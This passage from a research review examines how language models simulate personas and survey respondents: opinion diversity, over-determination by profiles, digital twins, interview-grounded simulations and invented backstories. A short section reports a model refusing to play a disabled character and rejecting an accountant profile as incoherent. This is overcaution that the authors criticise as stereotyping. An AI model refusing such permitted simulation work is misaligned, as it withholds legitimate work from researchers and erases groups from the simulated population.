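How a model arranges the attributes also affects how individual its characters seem. Llama 3.1 8B's introductions followed a fixed order, from greeting, name and age through work, hobbies and values to a closing summary. One of its characters, a 62-year-old French electrician, describes themself as "a proud non-binary Jew, living in this beautiful country of France", then lists health problems, gardening and patriotism. Qwen3-30B-A3B's story of a 63-year-old electrician in Chennai also draws on many attributes, but it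 connects them to events in his life, including the loss of his husband to cancer and an arrest.

Variety between texts is useful only if it reflects differences between characters, so the researchers compared each character's three introductions on seven features of style, such as length and the use of emotional words. In Qwen3-4B, differences between characters accounted for 51% of the variation, but the model relied on a template, and about 14% of its introductions began with the same sentence apart from names and numbers. MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions had the highest complexity of any model's, but differences between characters accounted for only 17% of their stylistic variation. Most of it came from chance differences between attempts. Many of these introductions acted out a scene instead of describing the character. In one, the character "glances up briefly, then returns to counting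 seedlings".

### Refusing characters that seem incoherent

Some characters were missing because a model refused to play them. HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce a person with an intellectual disability, and its refusals cited policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Such a rule can prevent an offensive portrayal, but it also removes disabled people from the simulated population.

In another case, HER-32B rejected an accountant's profile as contradictory, on the grounds that the character had no education and that someone neurotic and disagreeable might not suit a stable accounting career. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such profiles and treat the refusal as a form of stereotyping. Doubt about the missing education is understandable, since most accountants have formal qualifications, but plenty of accountants are anxious or difficult, so the judgement about personality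 is a stereotype.

The study doesn't report how often these refusals occurred, so they don't show that the problem is common. Even a few refusals can matter if they mainly remove unusual combinations of attributes. The remaining cast would look more conventional than the list of profiles, and an analysis of only the completed answers wouldn't show why.

### How much detail makes a cast more varied

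Every character in that study had 26 attributes, so it can't show whether shorter profiles would have produced more or less variety. Yao tested this by describing the same 20 people in four increasingly detailed prompts, from an occupation alone to a life story. The first prompt describes one of them only as an elementary school teacher, and the second describes her as Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman who teaches in Atlanta. For comparison, the model also answered 20 times as an ordinary assistant with no persona.

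Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each reply, leaving out remarks such as "as a teacher". Yao converted the opinions into embeddings and calculated the average distance between them. A higher number in the table means a more varied set of opinions.

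| | No persona | Occupation | Plus name, age, race, gender and place | Plus education, income, religion, politics and family | Plus life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
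| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.672 |

On average, the occupation alone produced 82% of the gain in variety from no persona to the life story. Adding the first set of demographic facts clearly reduced variety in GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Kimi, and increased it in DeepSeek and Llama. The next set made little difference. Adding the life story then increased variety in all seven models, but GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi still showed no more variety than with the occupation alone.

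Part of the large improvement at the first step seems to come from giving the model different people to play, rather than from added detail. Without a persona, the same assistant answers all 20 times, whereas the occupations create 20 different characters. Rotating through just five short personality descriptions, such as "analytical" or "skeptical", achieved about 37% of the gain from occupations.

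Yao suggests that demographic facts may narrow the range of opinions by evoking stereotypes or by pushing the model to be more consistent. The experiment doesn't test these explanations, and it adds several attributes at once, so we can't tell which one causes a loss of variety. The sample occupation prompt ends with "Respond from that perspective", but the sample prompt with Sarah Johnson's demographics doesn't, so that instruction could account for part of the difference between these two levels.

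Other evidence also suggests that detail adds little variety. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared short personas such as "a PR manager" with versions that added a clause about the manager's expertise. The researchers measured how repetitive the models' creative writing was, partly by compressing a file of replies, since repetitive text shrinks more. DeepSeek-V3's replies shrank by a factor of 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones, so the added detail accounts for about a third of the small improvement. The researchers concluded that short personas work just as well as detailed ones. This supports Yao's result only indirectly, because most of their measures capture wording rather than opinions, and the longer personas added no demographic facts.

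For each persona, Bhattacharyya and Singla averaged the models' internal activity during its answers, then measured the distances between these averages. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance was 14.4 when profiles gave only age and gender, 7.6 when they also gave education, and 5.9 when they added decision style and background. Describing the same attributes at greater length produced no such decline. Adding facts therefore made the internal representations more alike, but the experiment doesn't show that the answers became equally alike. In Yao's experiment, characters with a life story had more varied opinions than characters with only demographic facts.

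### More characters and more conversation

Adding characters can widen the range of opinions even when adding facts doesn't. Yao divided the 20 characters with life stories into random groups of five. Depending on the model, 59 to 82% of the types of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some mismatch is inevitable, since even two random halves of the assistant's answers differed on about 29%. The groups of five were also smaller than those halves, so they were more likely to miss an opinion.

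This is consistent with the finding that a larger cast fails to fix persona collapse, because a new character can contribute a new opinion while the cast as a whole still clusters in the wrong places. In Yao's data, going from five to 20 characters added many types of opinion but barely changed the average distance between opinions. Yao concludes that adding characters is more effective than adding detail, but the comparison is less clear than that, because pooling opinions from short and detailed profiles added about as much new material as pooling two groups of five characters.

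Group discussion can reduce some of the variety that personas add. When each character answered alone, personas with life stories produced 46% more types of opinion than no persona, after adjusting for the number of opinions. The gain was 82% when each character also answered two follow-up questions, but only 15% when five characters held a group discussion. On the question about assertive women, the group converged on childhood, the media and education as the explanation and remedy. In a separate test on one model, telling the group to voice disagreements didn't make its opinions more varied than a neutral instruction did.

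### Varied opinions can still be wrong

None of Yao's measures compares the opinions with those of real people. Suppose 80% of teachers favour banning phones in class and 20% oppose it. A simulated staff room split 50–50 would score higher for variety than the real one because it contains more disagreement, but it would underestimate support by 30 points. Implausible or irrelevant opinions can also raise the score. Yao calls diversity "necessary but not sufficient" for simulating a population.

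Human readers didn't clearly confirm even the differences in variety. Yao showed people pairs of replies from the same character at different levels of detail and asked which contained the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the occupation-only reply over the one with basic demographics by 38% to 29% of judgments, and over the one with a life story by 44% to 27%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The embeddings, by contrast, showed a small gain from life stories in most models. The readers had instructions not to count biographical details as new viewpoints, and they saw single replies instead of the whole cast. Some of the variety that life stories add may therefore be in how characters frame an opinion rather than in the opinion itself.

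## Synthetic answers compared with the real person behind the profile

Suchecki and Florès built each persona from a real participant in the European Social Survey, then compared the model's answers with the participant's own. Nobody can check the simulated opinions of Sarah Johnson, the teacher in Yao's experiment, this way because she is fictional.

The sample included 500 people from each of 28 countries. Each profile had 31 attributes, which were the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 ratings of personal values. These came directly from the person's survey answers, and no model rewrote them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions from the survey, on trust, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and satisfaction with life. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so they couldn't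 match their answers to earlier ones.

With this design, each synthetic answer can be compared with both the real person's answer and the typical answer for their profile. The researchers estimated the typical answer with a regression, a formula that adds up a contribution from each attribute. They fitted the formula on four fifths of the sample, predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth so that everyone had a prediction that didn't depend on their own answer.

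### Closer to the typical answer than to the person

The table shows average correlations over the 15 questions.

| | With the typical answer for the profile | With the real person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Real people | 0.44 | – |
| Regression | – | 0.44 |

Both figures of 0.44 are the same correlation, between people's answers and the regression's predictions. It shows how well a good statistical model can predict answers from these 31 attributes, and the language models' correlation was only about 60% as high. The regression had the advantage of being trained on thousands of other people's answers to the same questions. But people's unpredictability can't fully explain the low correlations, because the profiles contained information that the language models failed to use well.

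Other studies that match synthetic respondents to real ones also found weak agreement. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the answer patterns of synthetic participants in the World Values Survey overlapped with those of their real counterparts only about 40% of the time.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that synthetic answers are closer to the typical answer than real people's answers are. The correlations support this, but the distances support it less clearly. On a scale where the total variation among people is 1, the average squared distance from the typical answer was 0.81 for people, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5-mini. The models' overall averages were often wrong, which added to their distances. After the researchers shifted each model's answers to the correct average, the distances fell to 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini.

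Coming closer to the typical answers than real people do is also easy. Ignoring the profiles and giving the overall human average every time would produce answers only about 0.2 from the typical ones. The models' answers were further away than that, even with their averages corrected, so the models can't simply be giving typical answers.

### How much should a profile matter?

The total variation in people's answers has two parts:

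total variation (1) = variation between typical answers (0.192) + variation around them (0.808)

An ideal guesser would give everyone the typical answer for their profile. Its answers would vary by only 0.192, and the profile would explain all of that variation. These would be the best guesses anyone could make from the profile, even though an explained share of 100% looks like extreme over-determination. The share alone is therefore not enough to tell sensible averaging from exaggeration.

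In the invented retirement ratings from the first section, an ideal guesser would give every engineer and every nurse the real average for their occupation, which produces variation of 0.17 on the human scale. Model A, which got both averages right, also has variation of 0.17. Model B doubled the gap between the occupations, which quadrupled the variation to 0.67.

Both real models fail this test, as the next table shows.

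| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Ideal guesser | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The profile produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The regression could have missed patterns, such as an attribute that matters only in combination with another, but a more flexible method that allows for such combinations raised the human figure only to 0.208.

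The excess variation can come from overstating real differences or from adding differences that people don't show. To estimate the part that follows real differences, we can multiply a model's total variation by the squared correlation between its answers and the typical answer. Averaged over the 15 questions, this part is roughly 0.32 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini therefore gave real differences about the right weight on average, and nearly all its excess comes from differences between profiles that the human data don't support. Gemini both overstated real differences and added unsupported ones.

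The effect was largest on whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. The profile produced variation of 1.22 in both models' answers, which is more than the total variation among people. It accounted for 0.23 of the variation among people. On interest in politics, the profile accounted for less variation in the models' answers (0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini) than in people's (0.21). On that question, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people's. About one synthetic respondent in a thousand was "not at all interested", compared with one person in five.

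Suchecki and Florès still consider synthetic respondents suitable for comparing broad segments of a population. (Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, but the company had no part in the study.) Such a comparison may get the direction of a difference right but its size badly wrong. For example, the predictable differences between profiles on whether most people can be trusted were about twice as large in Gemini's answers as in real people's.

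### Why personal values dominate

To find out which attributes produced the predictable variation, the researchers added them to the regression in many random orders and averaged how much each one improved the fit. They averaged because related attributes overlap, so in any single order the one added first would be credited with most of the variation they both explain. The table shows each group's share of the predictable variation.

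| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Personal circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

Values had the most influence when one of them resembled the question. The next table shows the share for a single closely related value.

| Question | Related value | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
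| Personal responsibility for reducing climate change | Caring for nature | 25% | 54% | 62% |
| Whether government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment and opportunities | 14% | 48% | 67% |
| Whether children should learn obedience | Following rules | 10% | 39% | 67% |
| How religious the person is | Following traditions | 41% | 20% | 31% |

A model can connect valuing equal treatment with wanting smaller income differences from the wording alone. Among people, country was the best predictor of views on income differences, but the words "Poland" and "Norway" don't resemble the question, so a model has to know how opinion differs between the two countries to use this information well. Religion is an exception, since following traditions predicted people's answers better than either model's.

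When no value was closely related to the question, other attributes mattered most. For life satisfaction, the strongest were self-rated health and feelings about household income, for both models and people.

The prompt may also have given the values more influence, since they made up 21 of the 31 attributes and always came last, just before the question. The researchers didn't test another order. Models can respond strongly to country when a profile includes no values. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small open models on the same survey round, with 42 questions and 30 countries. Adding the country to a profile of age, birth year and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Richer profiles brought no consistent further gain, and agreement with individuals'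 real answers stayed negligible throughout.

An average of neighbouring countries' survey results, with no language model involved, estimated a country's opinions more accurately than any version of Wang's simulation.

Although values dominated the models' answers, the predictable variation was spread over more attributes than in people's answers. It was equivalent to 7.8 equally important attributes in Gemini, 7.2 in GPT-5-mini and 6.0 in people. This may be compatible with the attribute collapse that Rennard and Xypolopoulos found, because they tested one combination of identities at a time. A model could rely on one or two attributes for each person, but different ones for different people, and still appear to use seven or eight across the whole sample.

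### Opinions that move together

Knowing a real person's view on immigration tells you only a little about their view on obedience. To measure how far answers to different questions go together, Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain. It is 15 if the questions are unrelated and 1 if all the answers rise and fall together. For 15 questions, it works out as

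participation ratio = 15² ÷ (15 + 210 × average squared correlation between two different questions)

where 210 counts each pair of questions in both orders. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These values correspond to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

The synthetic respondents' views are therefore more consistent with one another than real people's are. A likely reason is that a few values influence many answers. If "equal treatment" raises support for redistribution, openness to immigrants and belief that other people are fair, those three answers will be correlated. The model's earlier answers can't have caused this consistency, because the model never saw them.

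### Asking again, and hiding the strongest attributes

Asking the same persona several times restored little of the variety found among real people with the same profile. GPT-5-mini answered all 15 questions three times as each of 1,000 personas. Two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variation between repeats was 0.098 on the human scale, 12% of the 0.808 that separates real people from the typical answer for their profile.

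Repeating the prompt also produces the wrong kind of variety. A real person who is unusually worried about the climate for her age, country and values will probably still be worried next month. A persona that answers "extremely worried" by chance may be only "somewhat worried" on the next attempt. The researchers didn't run this test on Gemini, which they set to a temperature of zero.

Another experiment hid the three attributes that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. For the question about personal responsibility on climate change, these were caring for nature, helping others and understanding different people. One version of the prompt left out the lines for these attributes, and another kept them but replaced the ratings with "not recorded".

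The variation explained by the profile fell from 0.427 to 0.230 when the researchers removed the lines and to 0.219 when they marked them "not recorded". The two results are similar, so the drop doesn't come from the shorter prompt. Just over half of the answers changed, compared with 29.5% when the researchers simply asked again. The answers also became more alike, with the most common option's share rising from 45% to 55%.

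In an earlier run that hid attributes one at a time, the second-ranked attribute moved into first place on 13 of the 15 questions. When the prompt omitted caring for nature, for example, helping others became the best predictor of worry about the climate. Suchecki and Florès regard this as their most direct evidence that the model works down a ranked list of cues. But removing the top attribute would move the second into first place even if the second predicted the answers no better than before.

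There is better evidence that GPT-5-mini relied more on the remaining attributes when three of the 31 were hidden. The other 28 explained 0.184 of the variation when the model saw all 31, and 0.230 when it saw only those 28. This increase made up for only 19% of what the hidden attributes had contributed, or 14% in the "not recorded" version.

Individual questions varied widely around these averages. Hiding the top three attributes removed about 90% of the profile's influence on whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, hiding the top three attributes increased the profile's influence by a quarter, and liking new experiences became the strongest attribute.

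GPT-5-mini's answers gave no sign that anything was missing, which the researchers consider the most consequential result. However, the prompt required the model to return only one of the listed options, so it had no way to express doubt.

### Are people too unreliable to compare with?

Survey answers contain noise. Someone who rates their trust in others at 6 today might say 7 next week, and no profile could predict the change. People's underlying opinions may therefore be more predictable than their survey answers.

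Suchecki and Florès tested this by dividing the explained share by an assumed reliability, the proportion of variation in answers that isn't random error. With a reliability of 0.7, the human share rises from 0.192 to 0.274. They corrected GPT-5-mini's share in the same way, using its stability across repeats, which raised it to 0.880. For the typical question, the two shares would be equal only if human reliability were 0.222, meaning that more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers was random error. The true reliability is unknown because the survey data don't include repeated answers from the same people.

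The objection is even weaker against the comparison on the human scale, because random error in people's answers adds only to the variation around the typical answers (0.808), not to the variation between them (0.192). An ideal guesser's answers should therefore vary by 0.192 however unreliable people's answers are.

Errors in the profile could also explain part of the excess. People's ratings of their own values are noisy, so someone who ticked "very much like me" for caring for nature may have meant only "like me". A model that takes every rating at face value, rather than treating it as a hint, will exaggerate its importance.

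Noise could more easily explain the difference in participation ratios. It weakens the correlations between people's answers and makes their opinions look more independent than they are. If every question had a reliability of 0.7, the formula above would give a corrected human figure of about 7.1, still clearly above the models' 5.03 and 5.31. At a reliability of 0.5, the human figure would be about 4.7, slightly below both models. The study's reliability test covers only the explained share.

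### Digital twins with 500 answers each

Thirty-one attributes may be too few to capture an individual. A digital twin is a model that stands in for one person and is usually given much more information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences.

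The participants then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same new questions. The researchers compared these full twins with simpler versions. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale.

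| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than twins with only demographic facts, but their answers correlated more strongly with people's answers. Peng and colleagues show how both can be true, using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

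Even with the extra information, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics, though the main analysis considers these traits one at a time rather than in combination.

The researchers conclude that the twins stereotype people by demographics. Their main evidence is that the full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' answers (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to real people's (0.252). This is weak evidence because two guesses from the same model will usually be closer to each other than to a person's answer, even if neither guess is a stereotype. A more specific example comes from one of the 19 studies, in which liberals supported price regulation more than conservatives did among both people and twins, but the liberals' twins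 exaggerated liberals' support. Suchecki and Florès also cite a separate analysis by Florès, which found that twins from the same panel were more predictable from a few profile variables than the people they represented.

The twins' correlation of 0.197 is low, but the new questions were hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers plus up to 650 people's responses to the new question, and its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no one's response to the new question, did as well as a version of this model trained on about 180 people. The best result, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the temperature at zero, and switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve on it.

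Much higher correlations for digital twins, such as those from a study using two-hour interviews, can reflect a different calculation. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, while the interview study calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose a survey asks people how much they enjoy chocolate and how much they enjoy parking fines. Twins that all rate chocolate high and fines low will do very well on the interview study's measure, even if their answers don't show which people dislike chocolate.

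## Interviews and life histories in place of identity labels

Adding attributes to a profile has seldom brought a model's answers much closer to those of the person described. Either models can't use that much detail, or age, race and occupation are the wrong kind of detail. A model playing the 62-year-old engineer would have less to guess if it had a two-hour interview in which she talked about her savings, her husband and her worries about an empty week. Several research groups have given models material like this, from interviews with real people to life stories that a model made up.

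### A two-hour interview

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults from interviews about their lives. They released a heavily revised version in November 2026 under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It uses the same participants but replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The results below are from the new version unless otherwise noted.

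An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The script starts by asking for the person's life story and later turns to subjects such as race and policing. Each participant's replies totaled about 6,500 words on average. After the interview, participants answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

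Claude predicted each person's survey answers from one of five inputs. Two were short: a demographic profile giving ideology, party, race, gender and age, and a paragraph in which participants introduced themselves as they might to a stranger. The others were the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, and the transcript and those answers combined.

For comparison, always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The last column of the table shows how far each input moved Claude's accuracy from 59.3% towards 79.5%.

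| Input | Correct answers | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

With the demographic profile, Claude did only about one point better than always guessing the most common answer. Guessing that way requires knowing how the whole sample answered, which is an advantage, so the profile may have helped Claude more than this comparison shows. But the interview added another nine points, which is strong evidence that a long prompt isn't a problem in itself.

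The self-written paragraphs did worst, although real people wrote them. Authentic detail helps only if it is relevant to the question. In one example, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions loving sports, nature, travel and family, which gives little indication of the writer's views on military spending or the existence of God.

The first version reported that simulations were 85% as accurate as participants' own repeated answers. That figure sounds higher than it is, because always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale in the new data. The 79.5% rate at which participants repeated their own answers is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Someone who answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random, will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" for them will be right 80% of the time.

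### What the model gets from an interview

A model could do well on the survey by finding answers in the interview transcript instead of inferring what the person would think. For example, both the interview and the survey asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, leaving 150.

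The first version tests what makes an interview useful in two ways, both with GPT-4o and 100 of the participants. It reports accuracy as a fraction of the participants' own consistency. Bullet-point summaries of the transcripts scored 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the full transcripts across all participants, so most of the benefit comes from the facts in an interview and not from the person's way of speaking. Transcripts with a random 80% deleted still scored 0.79, above the 0.71 for demographic profiles across all participants. These tests included the near-duplicate questions, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

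Other survey answers worked as well as the interview, but Claude had every answer except those it was predicting, including answers to closely related questions. For example, it had someone's opinion of sex between teenagers when predicting their opinion of sex before marriage. In the first version, the researchers withheld all answers in the same category as the question, and survey answers scored 0.76, worse than interviews. The two versions used different models, so the withheld answers may not be the only reason for the change.

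The survey answers also came from the same sitting as the answers Claude had to predict, so a passing mood could have affected both. When the researchers scored the predictions against the answers from two weeks later, accuracy was 68.5% with the interview and 67.7% with the survey answers. Accuracy with both combined fell to 70.7% but was still the highest.

Relevance may also explain why Peng and colleagues' digital twins gained so little from more than 500 earlier answers. The twins faced entirely new studies, whereas Claude answered more questions from a survey it had already partly seen. The two experiments also measured accuracy differently, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues caution that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting to predict someone's exercise habits.

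### Where interviews help less

Compared with demographic profiles, the richer inputs roughly halved several distortions in the simulated sample as a whole, but they did not improve results in the economic games. In one of these games, the participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to a stranger. The simulated players remained "hyper-rational", behaving more like the calculating players of economic theory than real people do. A life story may not reveal much about how someone would split $5. The researchers suggest adding records of what people actually do, or training a model specifically on human behaviour.

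The first version shows that simulations can exaggerate effects even with an interview. In one of five experiments, participants imagined being a typist with either a strong or a weak bargaining position and decided whether to offer a client a free sample. The difference between the two conditions was 0.33 standard deviations among people, 5.52 in simulations with demographic profiles and 2.97 in those with interviews. Interviews roughly halved the simulated effect, but it was still nine times the human effect. The reported correlation of 0.98 between human and simulated effects across the five experiments doesn't reveal this, because it isn't affected by overall scale and depends heavily on one experiment with a very large effect.

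The findings on social groups changed between versions. In the first, interviews narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-simulated political groups from 12.4 to 7.9 percentage points, and the gap between racial groups from 3.3 to 2.1. In the new version, the racial gap was wider with interviews alone. Interviews can therefore make simulations more accurate overall without benefiting every group equally. These gaps compare only the highest and lowest scores, so chance variation in a small group, such as the 53 Asian participants, can widen them. The comparisons also cover one attribute at a time, so they can't show whether the simulations are worse for, say, older Black women than for older people or Black people in general.

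Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. The study was designed and its data collected before the company was founded, but the paper was revised afterwards.

### Life events and a small adapter for each person

An interview captures a person at one moment, whereas *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used records that follow the same people for years. Its premise is that static profiles make a model more likely to treat a group's typical opinion as a fixed trait of each member.

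To look for this pattern, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the demographic profiles of 2,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents into three groups by social and economic status and calculated a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the groups' answers separate:

silhouette = (distance to the nearest other group − distance within own group) ÷ the larger of the two

If a person's answers are on average 4 units from those of their own group and 5 units from those of the nearest other group, the score is (5 − 4)/5, or 0.2. The average score was −0.02 for people, whose groups overlapped almost completely, and 0.19 for the model. The model's answers followed social status more closely than people's did. Suchecki and Florès measured the same over-determination in another way.

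The proposed remedy, LifeMem, adds two kinds of memory to a profile. The researchers tested it on 100 people who had taken part in all 15 waves of Understanding Society, a British household survey. The "life events" include changes in work, housing, health and family, as well as everyday circumstances such as having friends round once a month. A language model rewrote each survey answer as a statement, such as "You have never had trouble falling asleep or staying asleep."

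The first memory is a searchable list of these statements. For each new question, the system scores every statement by how similar it is in meaning to the question, then reduces the score by about 10% for each wave since the statement was made. A statement from ten waves ago keeps about 35% of its original score, so that score has to be almost three times as high as a new statement's for the two to rank equally. The five highest-scoring statements go into the prompt.

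The second memory is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model responds while the original model stays fixed. After every wave, the researchers trained each person's own adapter on that person's new events and up to four older ones. The older events help keep the adapter from losing what it has already learned. From each event, the adapter learned to give the person's answer to the original survey question and to restate the event in the first person. The test questions were never among the events.

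The table shows three of the four measures for Llama 3.1 8B. Lower is better in every column.

| | Mismatch in answers | Error in variety within groups | Mismatch in changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static profile | 7.15 | 0.384 | 0.389 |
| Profile and instruction against stereotypes | 8.15 | 0.407 | 0.359 |
| Profile expanded into an invented life story | 6.29 | 0.354 | 0.371 |
| Profile and five events from other people | 5.57 | 0.343 | 0.380 |
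| Profile and five relevant events from the person's own life | 5.29 | 0.316 | 0.365 |
| LifeMem | 3.45 | 0.289 | 0.333 |

The first column compares how often people and simulations chose each answer. It heavily penalises a simulation for never choosing an option that some people chose. If 20 out of 100 people pick an option that no persona picks, the score on a two-option question is about 4.6. The second column is based on the chance that two members of the same group give different answers. The third compares how answers change from one wave to the next.

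LifeMem did best on all four measures with each of three small models. Removing either of its two memories made nearly every result worse. But LifeMem's variety within groups was still well short of the human level.

### What two of the controls reveal

The instruction against stereotypes included the sentence "Do not assume that one demographic attribute determines another" and a request to preserve uncertainty when information was missing. Adding this instruction to the profile improved results in only four of the 12 combinations of model and measure. With Llama, it made the distribution of answers and the variety within groups less realistic, but changes over time more realistic. The instruction gives the model no information about the person to use in place of a stereotype.

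LifeMem's control with random events used the same format and number of events as the version with retrieved events, but took them from other people's lives. The random events still beat the static profile on 11 of the 12 combinations. With Llama, they produced 43% of LifeMem's improvement in the distribution of answers and 43% of its improvement in variety within groups. A good part of the benefit can therefore come from giving each simulated person different material, even if it is false.

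Events from the person's own life did better than other people's events, but the system chose the person's own events for their relevance to the question and the other people's events at random. A fairer control would use the most relevant events from someone else's life.

The adapters raise a similar question. Each adapter was trained on answers to the same survey that later supplied the test questions, so it could have learned how British respondents tend to answer that survey as well as facts about one person. Giving each simulated person someone else's adapter would help separate these effects, but the study doesn't include this test.

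None of the four measures compares a simulated person's answers with those of the real person behind the profile. If two people with the same demographic profile swapped all their simulated answers, every score would stay the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't describe their simulations as replicas of individuals, and they warn against using them to make decisions about anyone. Their results are evidence of a more realistic population, while Park and colleagues provide evidence of better predictions about individuals.

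### Life stories that a model invents

The case for invented backstories goes back to Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues' *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024). They prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 life stories. In one, a person in their 60s remembers going to school hungry and a mother who spent the child's allowance on roses. They chose base models because models tuned to follow instructions gave short, evasive stories and had skewed political opinions.

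An invented narrator has no official age or income, so the researchers asked the model demographic questions several times after each story to estimate the probability of each attribute. To match a story to a real survey respondent, they multiplied the story's probabilities for all of that respondent's attributes. For example, if the narrator has a 0.9 chance of being a woman and a 0.5 chance of being over 65, the story's score for a woman over 65 is 0.45. They matched each respondent with the highest-scoring story and added the respondent's real demographic facts after it.

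The table compares these stories with a plain list of facts, using six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. It gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where lower is better.

| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, plain facts | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, matched story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, plain facts | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
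| Mixtral 8x22B, matched story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Moon and colleagues conclude that backstories consistently outperform other methods. The table supports this for Llama, though the gains are small compared with the remaining gap between the model's answers and people's. For Mixtral, the matched stories did worse than plain facts on two of the three surveys. In another version, the model wrote a story to fit each respondent's demographics. This was Mixtral's best method on the first and third surveys, but it did worse than plain facts on the politics survey.

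Matching clearly mattered on the food and medicine survey, where assigning the stories at random raised Llama's distance to 0.270 and Mixtral's to 0.274, both worse than with plain facts. Random material helped in the LifeMem study but hurt here, perhaps because a whole life story can contradict the facts that follow it. For example, a man's account of his retirement might be followed by the statement that he is a 25-year-old woman. Five separate facts from a stranger's life are less likely to cause such a conflict.

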